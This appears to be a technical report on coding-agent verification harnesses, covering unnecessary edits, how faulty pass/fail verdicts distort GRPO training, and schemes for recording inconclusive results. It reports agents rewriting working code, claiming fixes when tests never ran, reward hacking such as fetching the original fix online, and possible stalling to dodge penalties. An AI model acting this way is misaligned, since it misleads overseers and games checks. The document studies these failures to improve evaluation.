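A successful final patch can't show every unnecessary edit the agent made. Suppose an agent fixes `average` correctly, then replaces `/` with `//`, notices that `average([1, 2])` now returns 1, and changes it back. The final patch is the same as if the agent had stopped after the fix, so undoing its blocks one by one can't reveal the extra edits. If the agent had not noticed the mistake and the tests had caught it, the run would have failed, and Goel and colleagues would have excluded it from the study.

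The run records give a rough idea of the edits that don't appear in the final patches. In 4,860 of the 6,728 SWE-bench Verified runs, the agent's own tests all passed at some point after its first edit to the source code, and in 62% of those runs the agent kept editing. The researchers examined 2,939 such runs in which the patch at that point already passed the task's tests. The later edits made a lasting change to source code in 208 of them and changed only tests, documentation or configuration in 1,472. In the other 1,259, the later edits left no net change. Some of these runs may have involved only scratch files that the agent created and deleted, so 1,259 is not a count of runs in which the agent edited working code.

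Repeated edits can also undo and redo earlier changes. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in short competition programs. The models saw only the current version, with no test results or record of earlier changes. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could make only one change per round. In sequences that began with a correct program, it broke a correct version in 29% of rounds and repaired a broken one in 6%. It often added a change, removed it later and then added it again. Both models are much weaker than current coding agents, and an agent that can run tests and see its own history has ways to escape such a loop.

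### What drives the unnecessary edits

Agents edit working code partly because of how the request is worded, and the best evidence for this comes from the FixedBench instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues used a language model to label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, the agent recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs and left the code alone in 65.5%. When the instruction also allowed it to change nothing, those figures were 81.0% and 80.5%. The permission changed what the agent did once it knew the bug was gone, not how well it understood the code.

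Not every unnecessary edit follows this pattern. When given only the bug report, the agent recognised that the bug was gone in only about a quarter of the runs that ended in an unnecessary edit. In the rest, it had apparently missed the fix. Agents that left the code alone were more likely to have checked the project's history or tried to reproduce the bug. In 87% of the runs with unnecessary edits, the agent fixed a similar problem that the report did not mention. The labels behind these figures are approximate, since about a fifth of those the model assigned did not match a manual check.

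A prompt's wording can also affect whether a model judges code to be wrong. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty versions of short programs and asked whether each program met its requirement. The models wrongly rejected correct code more often when the prompt also asked them to explain their answer and propose a correction. The study tested judgements rather than edits, but many review prompts for coding agents also ask for explanations and corrections.

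A general instruction to resist changes has the same drawback as the permission in FixedBench. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents whose users complained about code during a conversation. The agents edited source files after more than half of the mistaken complaints. Rules that told one model to stand firm made it ignore 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. Another method had the agent, before replying, record which claims about the code it had tested. This reduced unnecessary file edits by 38% to 60%, and the same model still attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports. The sample is small, but the result suggests that evidence about the particular code works better than a general preference for acting or holding back.

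Wang-Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Qwen2.5-7B, one of their models. They extracted a signal from the difference between its internal activity on programs it confidently classified as faulty and on programs it confidently classified as correct. When they reduced this signal, the model stopped editing, which preserved every correct program but left every faulty one unrepaired.

If agents edit because nothing has confirmed that the code works, a passing test should stop many of them. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by adding a correct test for the already fixed bug to each project. With the bug report alone, unnecessary edits fell from 35.0% to 27.3% of runs for Sonnet 4.6 and from 39.5% to 30.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Both rates fell further when the models had permission to leave the code unchanged. When the models had less evidence, with neither the project's history nor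 a ready-made environment, the rates rose to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 47.5% for GPT-5.4 mini.

These results don't show what would happen if the harness itself confirmed a pass. In FixedBench, the agent had to find the test, run it and decide that it covered the whole bug report. In Wynter's study, the checker gave the agent a definite result, but the agent also had a narrower instruction. A better experiment would use the same instruction and the same correct code for every agent, and have the harness report a verified pass to only half of them. Until someone runs it, the safer design is to give the agent evidence that the code works and permission to leave it unchanged. For example, the harness could report that `average([])` now returns 0 and that answering "no change needed" will count as completing the task.

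Training may explain why agents need that permission. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that models learn to act because most of their training tasks require a change. The training methods of some recent coding agents fit this explanation. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a system that keeps a generated task only if it has working fail-to-pass tests. *Li²SAO* (2026) bases its reward on the same all-or-nothing rule as SWE-bench, so an empty patch always earns 0. An agent trained only on tasks like these never earns a reward for leaving code alone. But neither paper describes how the models in FixedBench were trained, and Gloaguen and colleagues did not train any models to test their explanation. A direct test would train two models, only one of them with added tasks that have nothing to fix, and compare how often each edits correct code and how often each abandons a partial fix.

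## What pass-or-fail rewards teach agents in training

When a verdict is used as a training reward, usually 1 for pass and 0 for fail, a false failure can teach the agent to use a correct approach less often on later tasks. The strength of this effect depends on which other runs the training program compares with the failed one.

### Scoring each run against its group

Passing a task that the model nearly always solves says little about what it did well. Many training programs therefore have the model attempt each task several times and compare the runs. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each run an *advantage*:

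```text
advantage = (run's reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)
```

The term ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the run's actions more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose eight runs attempt the `average([])` task and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing run has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing run has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

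If a flaky test fails one of the two correct runs, the mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331. The correct run that still passes gets +2.65. The other gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong runs, so the program makes that run's actions less likely.

If both correct runs contain the same two-line fix, their combined advantage is still positive, at 2.27 instead of 3.46. The model still learns the fix, but more slowly. If the two correct runs solve the problem in different ways, the program reinforces one and discourages the other.

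If the test fails both correct runs, all eight rewards are 0. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all eight runs pass. A test that rejects every correct solution therefore only wastes computing time. Rejecting just some of them can do harm, because the model can learn to avoid the correct solutions that failed.

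Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the first example are then +0.75 and −0.25, which have the same signs as before.

### When random errors only slow learning

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a formula for the average effect of a faulty verifier. If *a* is the false-pass rate and *b* the false-failure rate, then:

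```text
expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward
```

The true reward is 1 for correct work and 0 for wrong work. If the verifier passes 20% of wrong work and fails 10% of correct work, the average reward is 0.2 for wrong work and 0.9 for correct work. Correct work has a higher expected reward as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. At exactly 100%, the verdict carries no information, and above that, wrong work has the higher expected reward.

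Changing the numbers that stand for pass and fail does not help, because comparing rewards within the group removes any shift or change of scale. Rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. For the same reason, Cai and colleagues apply their correction for known error rates after this comparison.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how such errors should affect GRPO over time. It predicts that the agent improves if 1 − *a* − *b* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. The researchers then trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately falsified rewards, and its accuracy changed direction at the predicted point.

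The mathematical model also predicts that an agent with noisy but informative rewards eventually does as well as one with perfect rewards, though it can take much longer. Without false failures, the share of wrong solutions eventually becomes inversely proportional to the square of the training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about three times as long. With false failures, the share is inversely proportional to the training time itself, so the same cut takes ten times as long.

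Real training stops long before that point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the results of the Python experiment at 1 − *a* − *b* = 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes. Tolerance of wrong rewards also varies between models. In a mathematics study in the survey, one model reached 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted, compared with 75.9% when none were. Another model collapsed when 30% were inverted, although the formula predicts that models still learn at that rate.

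### Errors that favour one kind of solution

The formula assumes that error rates are the same for every task and solution, but hidden tests rarely meet that assumption. A test that requires an unstated detail fails the same solutions every time, so repeated runs do not average out the error.

The average over all tasks can also hide a task whose tests reward wrong solutions more often than correct ones. Suppose the tests for one task fail 90% of correct solutions and pass 20% of wrong ones. Correct solutions then earn an average reward of 0.1, and wrong ones earn 0.2. GRPO compares runs of the same task, so accurate tests on other tasks don't change which of these runs it reinforces.

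*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested such errors using simple tasks and deliberately faulty checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% with a checker that passed wrong answers because of the word "python". When a checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither the overall error rate nor 1 − *a* − *b* reliably predicts such outcomes. They left code generation to future work.

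In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found examples of rewards that favoured something other than fixing the issue in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from GitHub. One task, from the data library pandas, asked for a warning that pandas would stop supporting a certain kind of input. The request gave no wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight runs, every run added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only because of that test, so the reward favoured recalling or guessing the wording over fixing the issue.

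In another task, the test required a second function that the request never mentioned. Thirty of 40 training runs fulfilled the request but earned no reward. The only rewarded run went beyond the request. Rewards like this could teach agents to make unnecessary edits, although Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether their trained agents made more.

### Why "cannot be verified" earns zero

Suppose a request concerns a payment service that the agent cannot reach from its test environment. The agent correctly reports that it cannot verify a fix and leaves the code unchanged. An empty patch earns 0, the same as a wrong patch.

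If seven other runs guess and one of them passes, the passing run gets an advantage of +2.65. The accurate report gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong guesses. A guess with a 5% chance of passing has an expected reward of 0.05, compared with 0 for the report. If the agent submits a patch with a warning that it could not check the patch, the warning earns nothing because the tests grade only the patch.

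This follows from the reward rule, but it doesn't show how much training changes what agents report. An experiment to measure that would have to include tasks the agent really cannot verify, and compare its reports before and after training. If every such report earned a fixed reward of, for example, 0.3, an agent would do better to report than to try whenever its chance of passing was below 30%. The training program therefore has to check that the report is true before rewarding it.

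### Three ways to treat an inconclusive run

The training program also needs a rule for runs whose check was inconclusive. It can score them as zero, drop them from the update, or rerun the check. Suppose that two of eight runs pass, five are wrong, and the test runner crashes on the eighth, which is correct. The table gives the advantages under each rule.

| Treatment | Each passing run | Correct run with the crashed check | Each wrong run |
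|---|---|---|---|
| Score as zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Drop from the group | +1.58 | none | −0.63 |
| Rerun, and it passes | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

When a machine failure prevents a verdict, scoring the run as zero discourages work that may have been correct. Dropping the run loses one example but doesn't mislead the agent. A rerun takes more computing time but recovers the example if the fault was temporary. If the rerun is also inconclusive, the program can still drop the run.

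At least one openly released coding agent was trained by a system that drops runs for a related reason. According to *DeepSWE Preview*, the system excludes a run from the training update if it reaches the length limit, the step limit or a 20-minute timeout. Together AI reports that this agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% in 200 training steps. The training method included several other changes, so it's unclear how much dropping these runs contributed. The agent is a separate project from the DeepSWE benchmark, which, according to Epoch AI, counts agent timeouts as failures and excludes only infrastructure errors.

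An agent can cause a timeout itself, for instance by repeating the same command for 20 minutes. If the program drops every timeout, running out of time carries no penalty, while submitting a wrong patch gets a negative advantage. An agent might then learn to stall on tasks it is likely to fail. That risk is inferred, and the measured results on dropping runs are mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which dropping cut-off answers helped when the length limit was short but not when it was long. A sensible rule is to rerun or drop a run when the environment failed, and to score it as zero when the agent's behaviour caused the problem.

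To apply that rule, someone has to find the cause of each failure. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a system in which a language model investigates a failed run and attributes the failure to the agent or to the task. The best version, which could execute code, came close to human judgement, with an agreement score of 0.833 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Human annotators scored 0.929 among themselves. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task, so a training program that dropped runs on that basis would discard many failures that were the agent's fault. Hu and colleagues argue that training on faulty tasks corrupts what the agent learns, but their evidence concerns the attribution of failures, not its effect on training.

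### What cleaner tasks did for trained agents

The most direct evidence on false failures in coding comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same model on different selections of SWE-Gym tasks. They first looked for tests that reject correct fixes, and confirmed each suspected case by running an alternative fix. They repaired some of the faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the request, and removed the rest.

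They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on four sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets were almost equally difficult for the untrained model. The third set replaced the original tasks that this model never solved in eight attempts, which is a common way to filter training data. The fourth was the audited set with added tests to catch false passes. The table shows the share of attempts that passed on tasks from other projects, averaged over three training runs per set.

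| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Agents trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than agents trained on the original tasks. The results of individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over the two benchmarks, all three audited runs improved more than all three original runs. If the two sets of tasks were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

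The improvement mostly reflects removing and replacing tasks, since only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired request. Repair did make tasks easier to solve, as the untrained model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task on 154 repaired tasks, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. Whether training on a repaired task works better than replacing it remains untested.

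Replacing the never-solved tasks had no clear benefit, even though 74% of those in the original set had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the sometimes-solved tasks. The model learned almost nothing from the never-solved faulty tasks because nearly all their runs earned 0. These tasks made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups with unequal rewards. Sometimes-solved faulty tasks made up 19.5% of the groups with unequal rewards, and a filter based on pass rates keeps them.

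Zhang and colleagues also removed the suspect checks from the tests of 20 faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved. When they reran the failed training submissions, 30 per cent passed. But fewer false failures may not explain all of the improvement, because the hard tasks in the audited set were also more often solvable and so gave the model more to learn from. The experiment used one model and one source of tasks, and language models decided which alternative fixes were reasonable.

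*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports a similar effect for another model. An agent judged whether each task's request was clear and whether its tests matched the request. Training on the tasks that passed this filter improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. Low-quality tasks were concentrated among those the model never solved, so the filter probably changed the difficulty of the training set as well as its accuracy.

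### False passes that an agent can learn to produce

Adding tests to catch false passes made no detectable difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The new tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false passes in a sample of training patches. Agents trained with the new tests earned about 13 points less reward on those 143 tasks. Grading patches from the agents trained without them on the same tests lowered their reward by nearly as much, so the agents trained with the new tests had hardly learned to pass them. The final benchmarks can't show whether the new tests helped, because the benchmarks' own tests also let some wrong patches through.

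False passes do more damage when an agent can produce them on purpose. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the intended work, for example by finding the original fix online. *The Verification Horizon* compared training with and without a monitor that penalised this. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of passes earned legitimately fell sharply late in training.

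Averaged over three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed without triggering it in 40.2% of runs, compared with 60.5% for the model trained with it. Runs that passed but triggered the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone looking only at test results would have preferred the model with more detected reward hacking. Because the same monitor both penalized and measured reward hacking, the figures can't show how much went undetected.

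### Graded reward models

A *reward model* scores an agent's run, often from 0 to 1, without running tests. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) presents reward models as one way to deal with wrong test verdicts and to reduce the resources spent on running tests during training. When every run in a group passes or every run fails, the verdicts alone give the agent nothing to learn from, but a reward model can still rank the runs.

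In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on records of coding agents' work and combined its score with the test verdict. The reward is the score plus 1 if a run resolves the issue, the score alone if it finishes without resolving it, and the score minus 0.5 if it doesn't finish.

This can reduce the effect of a false failure. Suppose one correct run passes and another fails by mistake, and the reward model scores both at 0.9. Six wrong runs also fail, and each scores 0.1. Adding the scores to the verdicts (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) gives rewards of 1.9, 0.9 and six of 0.1. Under the GRPO formula, the falsely failed run gets about +0.77, instead of the −0.38 it would get from the verdict alone. The example assumes that the reward model scores correct work highly.

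In Shum and colleagues' experiment, the agent trained with the combined reward scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Training with the reward model alone brought faster progress at first but weaker results later. A poorly calibrated reward model, whose scores did not match the chance that a run was correct, led to much worse results than tests alone. On Terminal-Bench, for instance, the agent trained with it scored 15.0%, compared with 30.0% for tests alone and 32.5% for the combined reward. The poorly calibrated model had been about as good as the other reward model at picking the best of several finished runs, so that ability alone does not show that a reward model is suitable for training.

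The group comparison can magnify small scoring errors because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If eight runs fail and the reward model gives seven of them 0.10 and one 0.11, the last run gets an advantage of about +2.65. That is as large as if it alone had passed the tests, though the 0.01 difference may be meaningless.

Graded scores also don't remove the need for accurate tests. Shum and colleagues used test results to label their reward model's training examples, so a test that consistently rejects one style of correct fix could teach the reward model to score that style low. Their experiment measured the benefit of adding graded scores to tests, but not whether those scores corrected false failures. Checking that would require comparing the reward model's scores for correct fixes that the tests had rejected with its scores for wrong fixes on the same tasks.

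## How to record results that are neither pass nor fail

A harness that can record only "pass" or "fail" has to record a crashed test run as one or the other. Developers of test tools faced this problem long before coding agents existed, and several of their systems have additional results with fixed rules for using them.

### Existing schemes

TTCN-3 is a language for writing tests, mainly of communications equipment. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, maintains it and published the 2021 edition as *The Testing and Test Control Notation version 3*. A source file from one implementation, *Verdicttype.cc* by Baranyi, Beres and colleagues, lists the verdicts none, pass, inconclusive, fail and error. A test can set any of them except "error", and can do so several times while it runs. According to the reference page *setverdict.html*, a later verdict can only repeat the earlier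 one or move further along the order none, pass, inconclusive, fail. A test that has recorded "inconclusive" can therefore still end in "fail", but not in "pass".

This order suits a test with several steps, because one failed step is enough to show a fault, and passing one step doesn't settle another that was inconclusive. ETSI's *LibCommon VerdictControl*, a library for TTCN-3 tests, sets the verdict to "inconclusive" after a timeout and "fail" after an error.

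DejaGnu, a test framework from the free-software project GNU, supports the five results of the POSIX 1003.3 standard. GNU's manual lists PASS, FAIL and three others:

- UNRESOLVED means that the framework could not determine the outcome, for example because the test did not finish as expected.
- UNTESTED is a placeholder for a test that nobody has finished writing.
- UNSUPPORTED means that the system lacks something the test needs.

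An older edition of GNU's manual also requires a result for every test that never ran, so that the test doesn't disappear from the output. It requires someone to settle every unresolved test as PASS or FAIL before the run counts as finished. According to GNU's *Core Internal Procedures*, after a severe error in the framework, DejaGnu changes the next pass or fail to UNRESOLVED because neither can be trusted.

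The choice between these labels affects what people notice. In 2020 DejaGnu's developers discussed how to label a test script that stopped at an unknown command. Bachmeyer (2020), in *bug#41824*, pointed out that a typical test run of the debugger GDB has almost a hundred UNTESTED results and no UNRESOLVED ones. A broken script would therefore be easier to notice if it were labelled UNRESOLVED.

The version-control program Git has a similar result in `git bisect`, a command that searches a project's history for the version that introduced a bug. A script tests each version and reports the result through its exit code. According to Git's manual, 0 means good and 125 means that the script can't test this version, perhaps because it doesn't compile. Every other code from 1 to 127 means bad, and anything else stops the search. If a skipped version is next to the one that introduced the bug, Git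 can't identify which of the two is responsible.

Software-verification contests, in which tools try to prove that a program meets a specification or to find a violation, also use a third answer. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* defines UNKNOWN as the result when a tool can't decide, crashes, times out or runs out of memory. An unknown earns no points, and a wrong answer loses points (Beyer, 2024, *Software Verification and Witness Validation*). If a fault forces the organisers to change a task after the task set is frozen, they mark the task void and leave it out of the score (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*).

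SV-COMP uses UNKNOWN for both hard problems and crashes, which is enough to score a contest. A coding harness has to choose what to do next, and that choice depends on the cause. It can keep a short list of results, as TTCN-3 does, and store the cause in a separate field.

### A verdict record for coding agents

Jarmak proposes a record that ties every acceptance decision to one version of the code, one version of the verifier and one environment. It also holds the time, a link to the raw output and a status of accepted, rejected or indeterminate. The following record adapts this to the averaging function after a crashed run:

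```yaml
result: inconclusive
reason: environment failed
check: average([]) == 0
code_version: a41f9c
original_version: 7d02be
verifier_version: tests-12
environment: python-image-88, machine 17
attempt: 1
time: 2026-10-05 14:02
raw_output: logs/5521.txt
```

In Jarmak's scheme, a result is "indeterminate" when there is no evidence that the verifier ran on the intended code. A pass applies only to the version that was tested. If the agent changes even one code comment after a pass, the new version has no verdict until the verifier runs again.

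Each repeat gets its own record, with an attempt number and a link to the same version of the code. Without the attempt number, a harness could rerun a flaky test until it passed and store only the pass. Jarmak compares this to drawing many candidates and keeping the luckiest. In this view, repeats are legitimate when the records show that only the environment changed, not the code or the verifier.

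Jarmak's "indeterminate" covers only failures to run. A test that accepts `0.0` but not `0` does run on the intended code, so the status would be "rejected" even though the work may be correct. The record above therefore uses the broader term "inconclusive", with a reason field to distinguish the cases.

A submission usually faces several checks, so the harness also needs a rule for combining their results. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one for programs that report financial figures. Each check returns PASS, FAIL or ABSTAIN. The overall verdict is REJECT if any check proves a violation, ACCEPT if every applicable check passes, and ABSTAIN if the evidence is insufficient. Fixed rules decide which checks apply, so the language model that prepares the evidence can't drop any of them.

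TTCN-3 uses the same order of priority, which also works for code. If the `average([])` test passes but the runner crashes during the regression tests, the submission is inconclusive. If the `average([])` test produces a valid failure, the submission fails regardless of the regression tests. For coding harnesses, the rule must also require that at least one check ran, because "every check passed" is trivially true of an empty list.

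On a set of financial questions, 76.7% of the answers that FinVerify accepted were correct, compared with 56.4% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge. This gap doesn't measure the value of the third verdict, because FinVerify also read the financial filings behind the agent's answers and abstained more often than the judge. The gap was smaller on two benchmarks where the only evidence was a passage and a table.

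### From test output to a recorded result

The harness can fill in the result and reason by answering four questions in order. Did the verifier run on the intended code? Does the unchanged code behave as expected? Does a rerun give the same result? Does the test check something the request states? A program can answer the first three, but the last takes judgement. This order avoids rerunning a test on the wrong version of the code, which would only repeat a meaningless result.

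For the first question, the harness checks that the identifier of the tested version matches that of the version the agent submitted, and that the intended tests reached their assertions. Jarmak mentions style checks that ran on an outdated copy of the code and a model judge that received only part of a change. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) made a helper script fail by leaving out npm, which it needed to run its tests. The script could still report that all tests were clean, although none had started.

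*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a Google system that proposes repairs when a developer's change fails its tests. As a last step before showing a repair to anyone, the system checks that the agent ran the tests in its final round. If the agent did not, the system runs them itself.

Answering the second question requires running the tests on the unchanged code, where only the fail-to-pass tests should fail. If `average([2, 4]) == 3` fails before the agent starts, a later failure is not evidence against the agent's change. FlowAgent skips tests that were already failing in the repository and tests known to be flaky.

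If a fail-to-pass test passes on the unchanged code, either someone has already fixed the bug or the test doesn't reproduce it. DejaGnu labels an expected failure XFAIL and an unexpected pass XPASS. The POSIX standard has neither label, which makes a plain PASS more ambiguous, according to GNU's manual. A coding harness can avoid the ambiguity by storing each test's expected result on the original code.

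The unchanged code also helps show who caused a crash. In one case Gao recorded, an agent fixing pytest deleted the return value of a neighbouring function. Pytest calls that function when it starts, so none of the four checks could run. When Gao restored only the return value, the requested check failed and the other three passed, so the agent had not fixed the original bug either.

In a similar case, an agent working on Django used a name it had not imported in a function that the test runner needs at startup. Both requested test suites ended before running any tests, and the agent claimed the bug was fixed. Gao labels such checks UNKNOWN, which is accurate for the tests that never started. But if the runner repeatedly starts with the original code and never with the agent's version, the change has broken something, and the submission's overall result should be "fail" with the reason "tests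 can't start".

Timeouts also need to be compared with the original code's behavior. ETSI's library can treat a timeout as inconclusive because a reply may get lost between two devices. But if the original code finishes a test in two seconds and the agent's version repeatedly exceeds the time limit, it is better to record a fail.

Comparing a result with that of the unchanged code is sometimes not enough. In the pylint task described earlier, the original code produces the same import error as a correct solution that lacks the function the tests import. Running the tests on a known correct solution shows whether the environment works. Benchmarks usually include such a solution, but a harness that handles new requests doesn't have one.

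### What reruns can and can't reveal

Suppose a flaky test fails correct code 10% of the time. After a first failure, the chance that three independent reruns also fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A wrongly written test, such as one that accepts only `0.0`, fails every time.

| How often the test fails correct code | Chance that three reruns all fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
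| 90% | 72.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Rerunning a failed test three times identifies most tests that fail occasionally, but it misses many that fail nearly always. It also can't distinguish wrong code from a wrong test. Suppose 300 submissions fail on the first run. Of these, 100 have wrong code, 100 are correct but failed a test that fails 10% of the time, and 100 are correct but failed a test that was written wrongly. Almost all of the second group will pass at least one of the three reruns. About 200 submissions will fail every time, and half of those are correct.

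The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If a test fails whenever its machine is busy, and the machine stays busy for an hour, three immediate reruns will all fail. Reruns done later or on another machine are more likely to give a different result.

When repeated runs of a test disagree, the harness should record "inconclusive". Accepting any single pass would let more faulty code through. A version with a bug that shows up in 90% of runs has a 10% chance of passing one run, but about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of passing at least one of four independent runs. Repeating the test on a known correct solution can show whether the test or the new code is unstable.

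Results that people already suspect often change when rerun. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects that build and test their code automatically on GitHub. Developers reran only 3.2% of builds on the same code, but 67.73% of those builds changed their outcome. Because developers chose which builds to rerun, the second figure is weak evidence of how often an average failure would change.

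### Does the test match the request?

A failure that remains after the first three questions is consistent and probably not caused by the environment. The harness must still determine whether the test is based on the request. It can do this once per test, before any agent starts, and store the answer with the verifier version.

A technique from FinVerify could help prepare that comparison. A language model has to quote the passage that supports each figure, and a separate program discards any quote that doesn't appear in the evidence. For a coding task, a model could quote the sentence in the request that supports each assertion. It would find a quote for `average([]) == 0` but not for the requirement that the zero be a floating-point number. This use is untested, and the program can't detect when a real quote is irrelevant to the assertion.

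A test can be valid even when no quote from the request supports it. For example, a competent developer would keep `average([2, 4])` returning 3 without being asked. The comparison therefore has to accept the project's existing behaviour and documented conventions as well as the words of the request. If the basis for a test is still doubtful, the harness can record "inconclusive: requirement not stated" and refer the case to a person.

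The same question applies to passing tests, because a pass is sound only if the test isolates what the request asked for. In another of Gao's cases, the request was to make Django's output object forward an explicit `flush()`, a call that forces waiting text out, to the underlying output. The test wrote some text, called `flush()`, wrote more text and checked whether the underlying output had been flushed. One agent added the flush to the write operation instead, so the test passed although the explicit call still did nothing. The patch also broke outputs that support writing but not flushing. Clearing the record of flushes just before the explicit call exposed the fault.

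### Too many inconclusive results

The third result can end up being used for every awkward case. A verifier that returned "inconclusive" for all submissions would never wrongly fail one, but it would be useless. Several rules from the older systems limit this overuse.

The harness should record "inconclusive" only with a specific reason and evidence, such as a log that ends before the first test or two runs with different results. An agent's doubts about a test are not enough. The agent may ask for another look, but it shouldn't be able to set the result, because it could then change a deserved "fail" to "inconclusive".

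Each inconclusive result also needs a next step and a deadline. GNU, for example, requires unresolved tests to be settled before a run counts as finished. A harness could allow three reruns and then hand the case to a person or close it as unresolved, but it must not record an unresolved case as a pass.

Repeated inconclusive results with the same cause usually point to a broken verifier. Git's developers discussed a version of this problem in *git bisect code 125* (King and Hamano, 2011). If the test script is missing, the shell returns exit code 127, which git bisect counts as a bad version, according to Git's manual. King argued against recording it as indeterminate instead, because the search would keep trying versions without success. King preferred to stop and tell the user that the script looks buggy.

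A coding harness can apply the same idea across submissions. If, say, five unrelated submissions in a row end with "environment failed", it should stop the batch and test the verifier on code whose correct result is already known. A team would set the number based on its normal failure rate. Counting each reason separately makes a sudden rise visible. In a combined count, a hundred routine "untested" results could hide ten new crashes, as in Bachmeyer's GDB example.

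FlowAgent shows why exclusions should be counted by reason. Its filters set aside 1,785,955 of 2,567,829 changes with failing tests (about 70%) before the agent started. This total doesn't measure the share of failures with unreliable tests, because the filters also remove changes with too many files, changes made by automated tools and changes that the developer has since edited.

### How agents read check results

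A good record helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. Gao gave language models records of test runs and asked them to report the facts and the verdict. In one condition, a Qwen3 model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the correct verdict in only 32 of those. In the other eight, it wrongly withheld a verdict. The sample is small, since the 50 responses cover 25 checks, each used twice.

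In a second experiment, two models produced 128 responses about 16 checks. All 122 usable verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts about the run, and another 11 claimed more than the check had covered. A harness can avoid some of these errors by determining the verdict itself and stating in the message what the check covered.

Agents' own checks are a poor substitute when the verifier returns no result. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench tasks. Language models classified the outcome of each agent's checks on its first complete solution as error, no error or unresolved. The researchers then ran the official tests on that solution.

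On average, fewer than 1% of the outcomes were unresolved. The solution was wrong in 92.65% of cases where an agent's check found an error, but correct in only 51.52% of cases where the check found none. So a harness should give weight to an agent's report of an error, but it shouldn't change "inconclusive" to "pass" just because the agent's own tests found no errors. The agents fixed only 49.36% of the errors their checks exposed.

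### A message for each state

The following messages give the result, the reason and the next action, and include the tested version where it matters. They are written for one original run and up to three reruns.

| Recorded result | Message to the agent |
|---|---|
| Pass | "All checks passed on version a41f9c. They cover the empty list and the existing tests. No further change is needed." |
| Fail: wrong behaviour | "`average([])` raised `ZeroDivisionError` on version a41f9c in all four runs. Correct this and submit again. You have one repair round left." |
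| Fail: tests can't start | "The test runner starts with the original code but not with version a41f9c. Repair the `NameError` in `stats.py` first. The requested fix is still unchecked." |
| Inconclusive: environment failed | "The test machine failed before any test ran, and three repeats failed too. This gives no information about your code. Leave it unchanged. You have not used up a repair round." |
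| Inconclusive: runs disagree | "One test passed twice and failed twice on version a41f9c. Look for a cause in your change, such as dependence on timing. If you find none, report that and leave the code unchanged." |
| Inconclusive: bug absent from original code | "The reported crash did not occur in the original code. Try to reproduce it. If it is gone, report that and change nothing. Otherwise, fix it." |
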